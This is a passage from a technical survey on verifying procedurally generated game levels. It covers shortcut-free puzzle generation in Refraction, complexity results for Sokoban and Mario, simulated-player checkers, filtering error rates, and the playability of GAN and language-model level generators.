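*Quantifying over Play* (Smith, Butler and Popović, 2013) describes a shortcut in a level made for a sequel to Refraction. A level designer and a learning scientist had designed the level to practise 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/12. They added two laser sources of 1/6 to catch players who add the denominators as well as the numerators and so believe that 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12. Much later, the team realised that 1/6 equals 2/12, so a player could finish the level with one of those sources, without adding anything.

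Some older generators could guarantee a minimum length for every solution. If a program finds the shortest solution to a maze, every other solution must be at least as long. But a shortcut in Refraction can use more pieces than the intended solution and still avoid the mathematics, so a minimum length doesn't exclude such shortcuts.

Smith and colleagues wrote the designer's tasks as formulas, in which p is a puzzle, s is the intended solution and t is any attempt by a player. Form(p) means the puzzle has the right form, such as a symmetrical layout, and Concept(t, p) means the attempt uses the intended idea. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies".

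| Task | Formula | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a puzzle with the right form | ∃p Form(p) | NP |
| Generate a solvable puzzle | ∃s, p [Form(p) ∧ Solves(s, p)] | NP |
| Find a shortcut in a given puzzle | ∃t [Solves(t, p) ∧ ¬Concept(t, p)] | NP |
| Show that a given puzzle has no shortcut | ∀t [Solves(t, p) ⇒ Concept(t, p)] | coNP |
| Generate a solvable puzzle with no shortcut | ∃s, p ∀t (Solves(s, p) ∧ [Solves(t, p) ⇒ Concept(t, p)]) | NP with an NP oracle |

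A complexity class groups problems by how the computing resources they require grow with the size of the input. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For solvable puzzle generation, the certificate is the puzzle together with its solution. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. For example, if the question is whether a puzzle is free of shortcuts, a single shortcut is a certificate for "no".

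An oracle is an imaginary device that immediately answers any question of a certain kind. A problem is in NP with an NP oracle if its "yes" answers have short certificates that a program could check quickly using an oracle for NP questions. Here the certificate is again a puzzle and its intended solution, and the program uses the oracle to check whether the puzzle has a shortcut.

Smith and colleagues also showed that shortcut-free generation is as hard as any problem in this class, because the required concept can be any condition that a program can check quickly. Ordinary answer set programming (ASP) can express only problems in NP. They therefore used an extension that experts consider hard to use, and wrote a translator so that designers would not have to work with the extension directly.

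### A generator and a tester that learn from counterexamples

The team already had one tool that made solvable puzzles and another that looked for alternative solutions. If they had run the two in sequence, the first would have kept making similar puzzles that all failed for the same reason. And if no puzzle could force players to use the concept, the program would have had to check every candidate to find that out.

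They used a solver with two parts instead. The generator proposes a puzzle with an intended solution, and the tester searches for a shortcut. If the tester finds one, the solver adds a constraint to the generator that excludes other candidates with the same flaw. For example, if an empty row lets the laser reach its target directly, the constraint might forbid leaving that row empty. If the tester completes its search without finding a shortcut, the puzzle has none.

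The designer writes an ordinary ASP program and adds rules that define which facts belong to the puzzle and what counts as using the concept. A seven-line program then enforces the requirement that every possible solution use the concept. For each candidate, it forms a set from the puzzle's design facts and the fact that the solution uses the concept. A shortcut solves the same puzzle without using the concept, so its set lacks that last fact and is smaller. The solver accepts a candidate only if no smaller set is possible.

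Smith and colleagues tried four requests on a 2011-era laptop. The blockers in the last one are obstacles on the grid.

| What every solution must do | Total time | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Use at least one splitter and one combiner | 7.26 s | 2.12 s |
| Use at least two splitters and two combiners | 18.9 s | 8.29 s |
| Join three source–target pairs and every given piece in one network | 152 s | 140 s |
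| The same, in a puzzle without blockers | 74.2 s | 67.2 s |

These times measure only how long the first puzzle took for each request, so we can't tell from them how much the time varies between runs. Still, the problem's worst-case difficulty didn't prevent useful results on a 10-by-10 grid with about 40 pieces. A human designer might use blockers to keep the number of solutions small enough to check by hand, but the last puzzle allowed many solutions, all of them complicated.

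A player can still place two splitters without understanding fractions, and Smith and colleagues did not test whether anyone learned more from these puzzles.

### Certificates for what exists and for what doesn't

One successful playthrough proves that a level is solvable, but no number of playthroughs without a shortcut can prove that a puzzle has none, because the next one might reveal a shortcut.

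| Property of a level | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | A playthrough | Proof that no play reaches the exit |
| Free of soft-locks | A way to the exit from every reachable state | Moves into a state, with proof that it is a dead end |
| Free of shortcuts | Proof that covers every solution | One shortcut |

A solver can prove that something doesn't exist by exhausting the possibilities. *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025) uses this method to check game properties that involve a fixed number of moves. A logic program describes the game, its possible moves and a violation of the property. If the program has no answer set, the property holds. But the record of such a search can be exponentially longer than the level. Short certificates would exist for every case only if NP equaled coNP, which complexity theorists generally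 believe is false.

Some levels have short proofs that no solution exists. Cooper and Bazzaz (2024), in *Literally Unplayable*, used such proofs to generate levels that look normal but are impossible to complete. Their solver marks a set of cells that contains the start but not the goal, and ensures that no legal move leads from a marked cell to an unmarked one. The player can't leave the marked cells, so she can't reach the goal. Anyone can check the proof by looking at the moves out of each marked cell. In the level with one key, states 5 and 6 form such a set for a player who has opened door B.

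The same technique can rule out one kind of shortcut. Cooper and Bazzaz generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels that are impossible with ordinary jumps but possible with an extra-high one, so every solution must use the high jump. A path for the player with the special move and a marked area for the player without it together form a short certificate of both properties. In games of pure movement, a designer can therefore require a special move and the problem stays in NP. The solver took notably longer on these levels than on levels that only had to be completable.

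Cooper and Bazzaz also used impossible levels to prove a property of a whole generator. If the solver shows that no level can both follow the generator's rules and be impossible to complete, then every level the generator can produce is completable. They found such rules for both a cave game and *Super Mario Bros.* The generator could then omit the constraints that require a path through the level, which made it faster. However, the levels had more open space and possibly less variety.

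### Games with very long solutions

A playthrough is a useful certificate only if it is reasonably short. Playthroughs are short in Refraction, where a solution is one arrangement of pieces, but in some games the shortest solution can be exponentially long.

To study how the difficulty grows, researchers generalise a game by removing limits such as the size of the level. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto storage squares and cannot pull them. Joseph Culberson showed that generalised Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. "Complete" means that the problem is in PSPACE and is as hard as any other problem in it.

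Culberson built puzzles that imitate a computer with limited memory. The player's moves follow the computer's steps, and each puzzle has a solution exactly when the computer accepts its input. Such a computer can run for an exponentially long time before it accepts, so some small puzzles have exponentially long solutions. Each move is easy to check, but these solutions have too many moves to replay in full. Unless NP equals PSPACE, some solvable levels have no short certificate of any kind.

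Video games can be just as hard. *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (2012) proves that deciding whether the player can get from one place to another in generalised *Metroid* is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Demaine, Viglietta and Williams (2016) strengthened an earlier NP-hardness result for *Super Mario Bros.* to PSPACE-completeness in *Super Mario Bros. Is Harder/Easier than We Thought*. They built doors out of ordinary game elements. Mario can open a door from one tunnel, must close it to get through a second, and can get through a third only while it is open. An enemy's position determines whether the door is open, and Mario moves the enemy by hitting the brick beneath it. A level with many of these doors can represent any problem in PSPACE.

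That proof of PSPACE-completeness assumes that the game keeps track of enemies outside the screen. The original game discards them and allows only a few moving objects at once. The same researchers showed that, under those rules, a program can quickly decide whether Mario can finish even a very long level. The number of possible situations grows only moderately with the level's length, so the program can list them all and search for a route to the flagpole.

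In *PSPACE-Hard 2D Super Mario Games*, Demaine, Hall and colleagues (2024) extended the door technique to thirteen more Mario games. They also proved that *Super Mario Land* and *Super Mario Run*, in which they couldn't build doors, are NP-hard.

### Mario levels that no program can always decide

Solvability is harder still to decide in some later Mario games. In *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels*, Demaine, Hall and colleagues (2024) proved that it is undecidable for generalised versions of four *New Super Mario Bros.* games and both *Super Mario Maker* games. This means no program can correctly determine, for every level of such a game, whether the level can be solved.

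Their levels imitate a counter machine, a simple computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. Two counters are enough to run any program. Each counter's value is the number of enemies in a particular place. One kind of tunnel makes Mario add an enemy. A second kind removes one, and Mario can pass through it only if there is an enemy to remove. He can pass through a third kind only when no enemies are left. The researchers can connect copies of these tunnels to make a level that Mario can finish if and only if a given program halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide for every level whether Mario can finish it.

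The level can be small, since a machine that can run any program fits on one screen of *New Super Mario Bros. Wii*. The difficulty comes from allowing unlimited enemies and removing the time limit. The real game has a timer, and its pipes stop releasing these enemies when eight are on screen.

Even in the undecidable versions, a program can confirm that a solvable level is solvable by trying all sequences of button presses, shortest first, until one succeeds. On an unsolvable level it may search forever, and no general method can determine when it should stop.

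### Checking particular levels

A level of fixed size in a real game has finitely many states, so undecidability doesn't apply to it. A program can in principle list the states and check for solutions, soft-locks and shortcuts, but this becomes less practical as the number of states grows. A Sokoban level with 30 floor squares and four boxes has at most 712,530 arrangements of boxes and player, which an ordinary computer can search easily. With 60 squares and 12 boxes, the maximum is about 67 trillion arrangements.

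Hardness results describe the worst levels that someone could build from a game's parts. MIT News noted that the 2016 proof was not an attempt to show that any commercial *Super Mario Bros.* level is PSPACE-hard. Designers have little reason to want a level whose shortest solution takes a trillion moves. If they accept only levels with solutions of at most 200 moves, every accepted level has a playthrough that a program can replay quickly.

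A generator doesn't have to decide every candidate level. It can give the checker a minute and discard any level the checker hasn't decided by then. This rejects some good levels but doesn't accept bad ones. A level passes as solvable only if the checker finds a playthrough within the minute, and as free of shortcuts only if the checker finishes its search in that time without finding one.

Experiments are needed to determine how often a checker finishes in time and whether it uses the game's real rules. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, Mario can sometimes slip through a wall at least two tiles high by jumping at it and then steering away. The original proof of NP-hardness assumed physics without such glitches, and it fails if the player can use them. A shortcut checker with the same assumption would miss any route through the wall. *Spacetime Constraints for Continuous Gameplay* (Vandara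 and Cooper, 2026) brought the solver's model closer to a real platform game by replacing tile-by-tile movement with continuous physics.

A legal sequence of moves may also be too difficult for a person to find or carry out. In *Certified Synthesis for Interactive Media*, Mawhorter (2025) argues that most formal analyses of games don't account for the abilities of human players. The dissertation develops ways to check whole generators for *Super Metroid*, with certificates that show developers what to fix when levels might be unplayable. Mawhorter describes the output of the resulting generators as "almost always correct".

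## Experiments with generate-and-test and simulated players

A generate-and-test program needs a way to recognise a good level, but it doesn't need rules for building one. This is useful when a game's physics are too complicated to write out for a constraint solver, because a program can test a level by playing it. Any guarantee then depends on how often this simulated player misjudges a level.

### Searching by score

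In search-based generation, the form in which the program stores a level, called its representation, affects both which levels the search can reach and how well it works. Togelius and colleagues point out that a 100-by-100 maze stored cell by cell is a list of 10,000 values, more than many search algorithms can handle effectively. At the other extreme, the program could store only a random seed, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated mazes, so finding a good seed doesn't help the search find a better one. The more useful representations are in between, such as a list of walls with their positions and lengths. If designed carefully, they can have high locality, which means that a small change to the stored data usually makes a small change to the maze and its score.

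Hard constraints reduce locality because a small change to a level can violate them. For example, one extra wall tile in a corridor can cut off the exit. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* identifies such constraints as the reason game levels are sensitive to small changes. Small changes to an excellent level may therefore produce many broken ones.

The designer also chooses an evaluation function, which scores each level. A direct evaluation function calculates the score from the level itself, for example from the number of routes to the exit. A simulation-based function has an artificial agent play the level and scores what happens, such as whether the agent wins and how quickly. In a racing game that Togelius and colleagues describe, a neural network first learned to drive like a particular person. It then drove every candidate track, and the score depended on how far it got,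 how much its progress varied, and how its top speed compared with its average. The agent can also learn during the test. One generator of simple arcade games gave low scores to rules that were impossible or trivial to learn, and high scores to rules that an agent mastered after some time.

Simulating play takes longer than measuring the map. Some of the searches in the survey by Togelius and colleagues ran for days, although others finished in under a second. Except in a few very simple cases, nobody has proved that such searches eventually reach the best result, so they have no guaranteed completion time and may never produce anything good enough.

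### Separate populations for valid and broken levels

A single score doesn't mark the boundary between acceptable and broken levels. Cameron Browne evolved board games using a score that *The evolution of fun* (Sorenson and Pasquier, 2010) describes as a weighted sum of 57 design criteria. In such a sum, good marks on 56 criteria can outweigh total failure on the other, even if that criterion is whether anybody can finish the game.

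A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for breaking constraints:

W(x) = Z(x) − P(x)

The search is guided by the score W(x) = Z(x) − P(x), where Z(x) is the quality of level x and P(x) is its total penalty. Suppose a beautiful level with a walled-off exit has a quality of 90, and a dull but solvable level has 50. If the penalty for the broken level is 30, it scores 60 and wins. If the penalty is 1,000, it loses, but the search also immediately throws away every other broken level, including those one tile away from being excellent. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008) point out in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* that there is no known way to derive the right penalty from first principles.

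Their method keeps two populations, so the program never has to weigh quality against validity. Applied to levels, it works like this:

1. Create some candidates and test each one against the hard constraints. Put those that pass in the feasible population and the others in the infeasible population.
2. In the feasible population, choose parents by quality alone.
3. In the infeasible population, choose parents by how little they violate the constraints, and ignore their quality.
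4. Within each population, make children by combining parents and changing them at random.
5. Test every child and put it in the population where it belongs, whichever one its parents came from.
6. Repeat from step 2.

If a level with a walled-off exit produces a child with a gap in the wall, the child moves to the feasible population. Since the program ignored quality when it chose the parents, the child may be quite unlike the levels already there. Kimbrough and colleagues traced the origins of the best solutions in general optimisation problems and found that the infeasible population influenced those solutions and sometimes supplied most of their material.

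Everything in the feasible population has passed the test, but that population may be empty. In one case study that Kimbrough and colleagues mention, the search took more than 2,500 generations to find a feasible solution. Finding none in 2,000 generations therefore doesn't show that the task is impossible. If the test is a simulated player, what counts as feasible also depends on that player's abilities.

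### Reference agents as checkers

A reference agent is a program whose success or failure at a level stands in for a player's. The most reliable methods produce a playthrough while generating the level. Taylor and Parberry (2011) did this for Sokoban, where finding a solution to a finished level can require a very long search. Their generator starts with every box on a storage square and works backwards, pulling boxes instead of pushing them. Each pull is a legal push in reverse, so every position it reaches has a solution. The generator picks a starting position far from the solved one, and reversing the pulls that led there gives a solution, which proves that the level can be solved.

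The platform game *Cloudberry Kingdom* (2013) runs a simulated player through each level while building it. The generator keeps the platforms needed for the run and removes obstacles that would hit the player. The same run therefore completes the finished level, although a person may find it hard to match.

Other systems test candidates after generating them. In *Generating and Adapting Game Mechanics*, Zook and Riedl generate rules for what a player can do, such as the spells in a role-playing game. A constraint solver proposes a set of spells that meets the designer's requirements, such as that casting any spell uses up a resource. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then looks for a way to win sample battles with those spells without dying. If it finds none, the solver proposes another set. A plan proves that the player can win that battle under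 the modelled rules, but not that they can win battles the designer left out of the sample.

Researchers often use an agent based on the search method A* to test *Super Mario Bros.* levels, including to score those from machine-learned generators. The agent tries out button presses in a copy of the game's physics, always continuing from the state with the lowest total of time used so far and estimated time to the end of the level.

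Such an agent can reject a level that people could finish. It may run out of time, or its estimate may keep steering it right when the only route starts to the left. Repeated attempts help if its play varies. Luo and colleagues describe one test in which an A* agent had up to five attempts at each level.

The agent can also finish levels that people can't. Because it picks a button on every frame, it can reliably land on a tiny ledge between two moving enemies. Such a level is a false accept if the specification requires that a typical player can finish it, but if the only requirement is that some legal sequence of moves reaches the exit, the result is correct and the problem is a specification gap. A designer can slow the agent's reactions or add errors to its timing, but then it will also reject some levels that skilled players could complete.

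An agent's win is also weak evidence of a level's properties other than solvability. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent trained to maximise its score may repeat one safe route and never try optional mechanics or recover from a failure. Such an agent could finish a level with many soft-locks without entering any of them.

### The arithmetic of filtering

A short formula gives the share of accepted levels that are good for any generator and checker. Let p be the share of candidates that are good, f the share of good candidates that the checker rejects, and e the share of bad candidates that it accepts. The checker then accepts p(1−f) good candidates and (1−p)e bad ones, as shares of all candidates, so

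good share of accepted outputs = p(1−f) / (p(1−f) + (1−p)e)

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of good levels and accepts only 1% of bad ones:

| Good share of candidates (p) | Good share of accepted levels | Candidates needed per accepted level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 2.2 |
| 17% | 94.9% | 6.2 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 53 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 92 |

The value of p can be low. Nasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Mortar, a system that generates small games with a language model, and found that only about 17% of the generated games worked.

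The effect of a weak generator is easier to see with odds, the number of good levels for each bad one. Filtering multiplies the odds by (1−f)/e, which is 90 for this checker, so a generator with odds of 1 to 99 ends up with odds of 90 to 99. For that generator to yield 999 good levels for every bad one, the checker would have to accept only about nine of every million bad levels.

If the checker accepts a level only after replaying a successful playthrough in the real game, e is zero and every accepted level is solvable, even if the checker rejects nine out of ten solvable levels. Properties that lack this kind of proof are harder to guarantee. The formula also applies to the tests that programmers run on code written by a language model.

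A second checker can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checkers with the error rates above would together accept only 0.01% of bad levels, and at p = 1% the share of accepted levels that are good would rise from 47.6% to 98.8%. But two agents that use the same simplified physics will tend to accept the same impossible jumps, so the second adds much less than an independent checker would.

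### Searching harder for a better score

The formula assumes that the error rates stay the same, but a search that uses the checker's score can change them. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the agent's physics and so scores higher than any properly working level. A program that keeps the best of 100 random candidates has about a 1% chance of choosing a flawed one. With the same checker, a program that keeps the best of 100,000 is almost certain to do so.

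An evolutionary search finds high-scoring levels more efficiently than random sampling, so it may need far fewer candidates to find flawed levels that score well. It then copies and varies those levels because they score best. A false-accept rate measured on random levels can therefore greatly understate the rate among the levels that a search returns. Luo and colleagues cite a similar problem, in which agents trained inside a learned simulation of a game can learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

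The two-population method uses a strict test for validity and a separate score for quality, so a high quality score can't make up for failing the validity test. But the validity test can itself be wrong, and an invalid level that passes by mistake can become a parent of new levels. A designer can catch some of these errors by having people, or a different checker that played no part in the search, check the final levels.

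### Mortar and people's preferences

Nasir and colleagues built Mortar to invent game mechanics, which are rules such as letting the player summon allies or pull objects with a magnet. A language model writes each mechanic in Python, and a search combines mechanics into complete games. The search selects for games that reward skill, on the theory that a stronger player should do better than a weaker one in a well-designed game.

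Five reference agents play each game. Three use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that estimates the value of a move by trying many continuations, with 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 iterations. The fourth acts at random, and the fifth does nothing. The system ranks the agents by their results and compares this ranking with the expected one using Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / 10

Five agents form ten pairs. C counts the pairs that finish in the expected order, and D counts those that finish in the opposite order. A value of 1 means the whole ranking is as expected, and −1 means it is reversed. The game *AllyCraft* scored 0.8 because only the random and do-nothing agents changed places.

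To compare this measure with human preferences, Nasir and colleagues had people play three pairs of generated games. The preprint reports ten participants, while Luo and colleagues give 14 for the version published later in 2026. Both report that people agreed with the agents about two pairs and disagreed about the third. In the preprint, each game's total is its votes for being interesting, novel, fun and easy to understand, minus its votes for being frustrating:

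| Pair | Kendall's tau | Total from ten players |
|---|---|---|
| *TreasureHunt* / *HuntBreakout* | 0.4 / 0.5 | 3 / 22 |
| *AllyCraft* / *CrystalCavernsCommander* | 0.8 / 0.3 | 17 / 6 |
| *MagneticProwess* / *HeroHunt* | 0.6 / 0.3 | 10 / 16 |

Agreement in two of three pairs is very little evidence either way, because coin tosses would do at least that well half the time. The reversal in the third pair is also weaker than it looks, since half of the six-point gap came from frustration and only one more person chose *HeroHunt* as the more fun game. The size of the difference in tau was a poor guide to the gap in votes, since the pair with the smallest difference had the largest gap. The study gives little reason to let the agents choose between two working games without asking people.

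Agents may be more useful for ranking difficulty. In experiments that Luo and colleagues describe, language-model agents played the word game *Wordle* and the card game *Slay the Spire* worse than an average person, but the number of guesses they needed in *Wordle* still correlated with the average for human players. In *Slay the Spire*, the agents' remaining health after fighting a boss correlated with human players' win rates against that boss. A designer could use such results to order levels by difficulty, but would still need human data to decide which ones are too hard.

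### Queries about three-dimensional obstacle courses

Majercik, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games*, describe the tool that returns playthroughs on request for obstacle courses built for the game platform Roblox. They call the requests constrained solvability queries. A designer can use them to rule out regions, limit jumps, require the route to pass through certain regions, or set a time limit for reaching the goal.

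The tool searches with a version of the Go-Explore algorithm. It divides the possible situations in the game into bins and stores one situation for each bin it has reached. It repeatedly returns to a stored situation, preferring bins it has rarely explored, and tries more actions from there. The first time it explores from a new situation, it uses an agent trained on generated courses. After that, it acts at random, usually repeating its previous action.

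That trained agent would have made a poor checker by itself. It rarely solved the courses that people designed, because they often contained arrangements unlike those in its training. It was more helpful as a guide to the search, cutting the average time on the slowest third of 56 recorded queries by more than 15 seconds. Those averages count a query that failed after 90 seconds as if it had taken exactly 90, so they understate the time the hardest queries would need.

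Roblox is too slow for such a search, so the tool runs an approximate copy of the course on a graphics processor. It simulates about 8,000 games in parallel, completing more than 39 hours of play in ten seconds. Majercik and colleagues adjusted the copy's physics until recorded actions led to nearly the same positions as in Roblox. A jump that barely succeeds in the copy might fail in Roblox, so a guarantee would require replaying the route there.

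In the researchers' own case study, the player was supposed to ride a thin platform and fit through gaps in a series of walls. The tool found a route over the first wall, so the designer raised the wall and ran the search again. This time the tool found nothing, and the designer concluded that the change had worked. Finding the route had proved that the shortcut existed, at least in the copy of the game, but failing to find one after the change didn't prove that no shortcut remained.

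The tool was still useful to designers who didn't need proof. Four outside designers, three of them professionals, used it to build their own courses. One wanted an extremely difficult jump through a ring of lava and learned that players could skip the ring. The designer then shrank the goal and widened the ring, and the next query returned a route that didn't take the shortcut. The tool could show this designer possible play on courses that were too hard to test comfortably by hand.

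Six college-age players, none with much experience of obstacle courses, then tried courses from the design studies. After finishing a course, each player tried to find a harder way through it. In the three examples Majercik and colleagues present, the players took the routes the designers expected. This is good evidence that people can complete these routes, which the simulated player alone couldn't establish. Tests with six people can't rule out other routes, and the study doesn't measure how often the tool misses a solution or finds one that people can't perform.

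### Sampling a whole generator

Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead introduced expressive range analysis in 2010 for a generator of platform game levels. They measured each level's linearity, which is how closely its platforms follow a straight line, and its leniency, which is how forgiving it is of a player's mistakes. Plotting thousands of levels by these two measures shows which kinds the generator makes often or rarely, and how this changes when a designer adjusts a setting.

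An empty area on such a plot can mean that the generator can't make levels of that kind, or only that none appeared in the sample. Broken levels present the same difficulty. If a share q of a generator's levels is broken, the chance that n independent samples contain no broken level is (1−q)ⁿ. The largest q for which this chance is still at least 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is the limit at 95% confidence, and for 1,000 levels it gives the familiar 0.3%. To get the limit down to one in a million, a designer would have to test about three million levels without finding a single failure.

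The calculation also assumes that the checker detects every broken level in the sample. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n. The sample must also come from the generator that players will use, with the same settings, because a change that makes caves narrower could make a very rare failure common.

Sometimes a designer can make the possibility space small enough to test all of it instead of a sample. One early system that Togelius and colleagues describe searched for balanced board games among only 5,616 sets of rules, few enough for a program to test them all. Similarly, the developers of a game that makes levels from random seeds can test a million seeds before release, discard those that fail, and have the game choose only from the rest. If the checker never accepts a bad level, every level a player can receive is good.

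## Experiments with machine-learned level generators

The methods described so far require someone to write rules for a good level, or at least a test for one. A machine-learned generator needs neither, because it learns from example levels. Its levels usually look right, but players often can't finish them.

### What a model learns by imitation

A network that generates a level one tile at a time learns to predict each tile from the tiles before it. Training penalizes a misplaced coin about as much as a block that seals the only way out, since each is one wrong tile among hundreds. Small errors also add up. If finishing a level depends on 100 tiles, and the network gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, then all 100 will be right in only 37% of levels.

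A level can also have perfect local patterns and still be impossible to finish. *Controllable Game Level Generation* (2024) used the constraint-based generator Sturgeon to make 9,000 playable and 9,000 unplayable pieces of *Super Mario Bros.* levels with similar local tile patterns. A model that has learned only which tiles go together has no basis for distinguishing the playable pieces from the unplayable ones. The usual training data help little because they come from published games and contain no unplayable levels.

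Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to imitate real examples. *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks* (Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues, 2020) explains that, under idealised assumptions and with enough data, a GAN's outputs follow the same distribution as its examples, so if every example is valid, every output is too. But learning a complicated rule, such as that a player must be able to get from one end of a level to the other, can take an impossibly large number of examples, and collections of levels are small. In one of the paper's experiments, the training set was 123 overlapping pieces of a single Mario level.

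Machine-learned generators can break even simple local rules. *A Novel CNet-assisted Evolutionary Level Repairer* (2020) notes that a GAN trained on Mario levels may produce broken pipes because it doesn't learn which tiles have to appear together.

### Playability rates from 2016 to 2023

Summerville and Mateas (2016), in *Super Mario as a String*, treated each tile of a Mario level as a character in a string. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items, on 39 levels. They compared eight formats for the string and generated 4,000 levels with each. Every column was 16 tiles tall, as in the originals, although nothing in the program enforced this. But when the network learned from the tiles alone, a simulated player could finish only 37% to 67% of the levels, depending on the format.

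In four of the eight formats, the researchers also marked the routes that a simulated player took through the original levels, and the rates rose to between 93% and 97%. The marks turn a property of the whole level into a local one, because each step of the route only has to connect to the previous step. The network generates a playthrough along with the level. Unlike one from a constraint solver, this playthrough may include an impossible jump, so a program has to replay it before it can prove that the level is playable. The comparison may also favour the marked formats, because the researchers apparently used the same kind of simulated player to produce the routes and to test the results.

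Later researchers tried other networks and games. Di Liello and colleagues trained ordinary GANs on two especially hard Mario levels, as a baseline for their own method. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2020), Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues trained a GAN on a simplified *Legend of Zelda*, in which the player fetches a key and leaves by a door. In *Level Generation Through Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Earle and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write Sokoban levels. In *MarioGPT* (2023), Sudhakaran, González-Duque and colleagues adapted a smaller version of GPT-2 to Mario, using 37 levels with marked routes.

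| Generator | Game | Playable | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, tiles only | *Super Mario Bros.* | 37–67% | Simulated player |
| LSTM, with routes | *Super Mario Bros.* | 93–97% | Simulated player |
| GAN (Di Liello and colleagues) | *Super Mario Bros.* | 10% and 13% | A* agent |
| GAN (Zhang and colleagues) | *Zelda* | 24% | Fixed list of playability criteria |
| GPT-2 | Sokoban | 54% | Format check, then A* search of up to 150,000 steps |
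| MarioGPT | *Super Mario Bros.* | 88% | A* agent, five runs per level |

These rates don't form a trend, because the games, the training and the tests all differ. When Sudhakaran and colleagues trained an LSTM of the 2016 design and tested it with their own agent, only about 31% of its levels passed. Each figure also includes the test's errors. For example, the 54% for Sokoban is a lower bound, since some rejected levels may have solutions that the search didn't find in time.

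A high playability rate can also come from copying the training levels. When Todd and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 0.1% of their 438,000 Sokoban levels, 80% of its output was playable, but none of it was new. Training on the whole set lowered playability to 54% but made 97% of the levels new. In a small trial, the larger GPT-3, trained on 282 levels made by a human designer, produced 88% playable levels but only 9% new ones. Adding flipped and rotated copies of the training levels raised these figures to 93% and 70%, though this result comes from a single training run.

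The same study shows that a property is much easier to control when the model can count it. When Todd and colleagues asked GPT-2 for a certain proportion of empty space, it came within one percentage point every time. Finding the length of a solution usually requires solving the puzzle, and GPT-2 came within five moves of the requested length only 17% of the time, which they attributed to chance.

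MarioGPT writes a route through each level it generates, but the route does not guarantee that the level is playable. In playable levels, the written route was on average about one tile above or below the route the agent took. In unplayable levels, the average gap was 4.6 tiles. Some written routes stayed in the air for too long, probably because the program that marked routes in the training levels took little account of gravity.

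### Repairing levels with an optimiser

Zhang and colleagues kept their GAN and corrected its levels afterwards with mixed-integer programming. In this method, a solver minimises a quantity while satisfying a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The constraints required one object in each cell, exactly one player, one key and one door, an unbroken outer wall, and a limit on the number of enemies.

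They expressed reachability as a flow from cell to cell. Every cell must satisfy

supply + flow in = demand + flow out

Only the player's cell can supply flow. The key and the door must each absorb one unit, and no flow can leave a wall or the door. The equations therefore have a solution only if open routes lead from the player to the key and to the door.

To change the level as little as possible, the solver minimises a total penalty. Moving an object by one cell adds 1, and deleting it adds 10. If the solver had only minimised the number of changed tiles, it might have filled a hole in the outer wall by turning an enemy into a wall. With these penalties, it swaps the enemy with a neighbouring wall tile and keeps both.

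A solver repaired 1,000 levels generated by a GAN, raising the share of playable ones from 24.3% to 100% and the share that was both playable and distinct from 12.9% to 85.1%. Each repair took 0.13 seconds on average. Random arrangements of tiles also all became playable after repair, so the guarantee came entirely from the solver, and the GAN contributed only style. Even that contribution was modest by one measure, the shortest route from key to door, which averaged 12.5 steps in human-made levels, 8.6 in repaired GAN levels and 7.8 in repaired random ones.

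The guarantee covers only the written conditions. The flow equations treat the level as a fixed map, so they don't show that a player can get past moving enemies, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a repaired level may be too hard to play. They also repaired *Pac-Man* levels, at 3.22 seconds each, but thought they would have to approximate the jumping physics of a game like Mario.

### Building constraints into training

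Di Liello and colleagues tried to prevent invalid levels by changing how the GAN learns. They added a penalty to the generator's training:

penalty = −λ log P(valid)

P(valid) is the probability that the generator's output meets the constraint, and λ sets the penalty's weight. With natural logarithms and λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 when 10% of the output is valid and 0.1 when 90% is valid.

Calculating P(valid) means adding up the probabilities of all valid levels, which is impractical for a complicated rule. For pipes, the researchers instead applied the rule to each two-by-two block of tiles. For instance, the left side of a pipe had to continue below its top left corner. For playability, they trained a second network on an A* agent's routes to predict which tiles a player could reach, and based the penalty on its predictions.

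The share of levels with valid pipes rose from 47.6% to 83.2%. On the two hard Mario levels, the share that the A* agent could finish rose from 9.8% to 71.6% for one and from 13.0% to 62.3% for the other. When the penalty was too strong, the generator could avoid invalid pipes by making no pipes, which met the rule as written but not what the researchers wanted. They introduced the penalty only after 5,000 of the 12,000 training rounds and raised it slowly, which preserved about 82% of the pipe tiles.

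Constrained training doesn't guarantee that any particular level is valid. In an idealised model, an infinitely strong penalty would eliminate invalid levels, but Di Liello and colleagues note that the model's assumptions often fail in practice. They advise users to validate each output when an invalid one would matter. Constrained training raised the success rate from 9.8% to 71.6%, which reduces the number of candidates a generate-and-test program needs for each playable level from about ten to 1.4. Each candidate takes about 40 milliseconds to generate. Searching the ordinary GAN for playable levels gave similar success rates, but took about 22 minutes per level.

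### Playability as a reward

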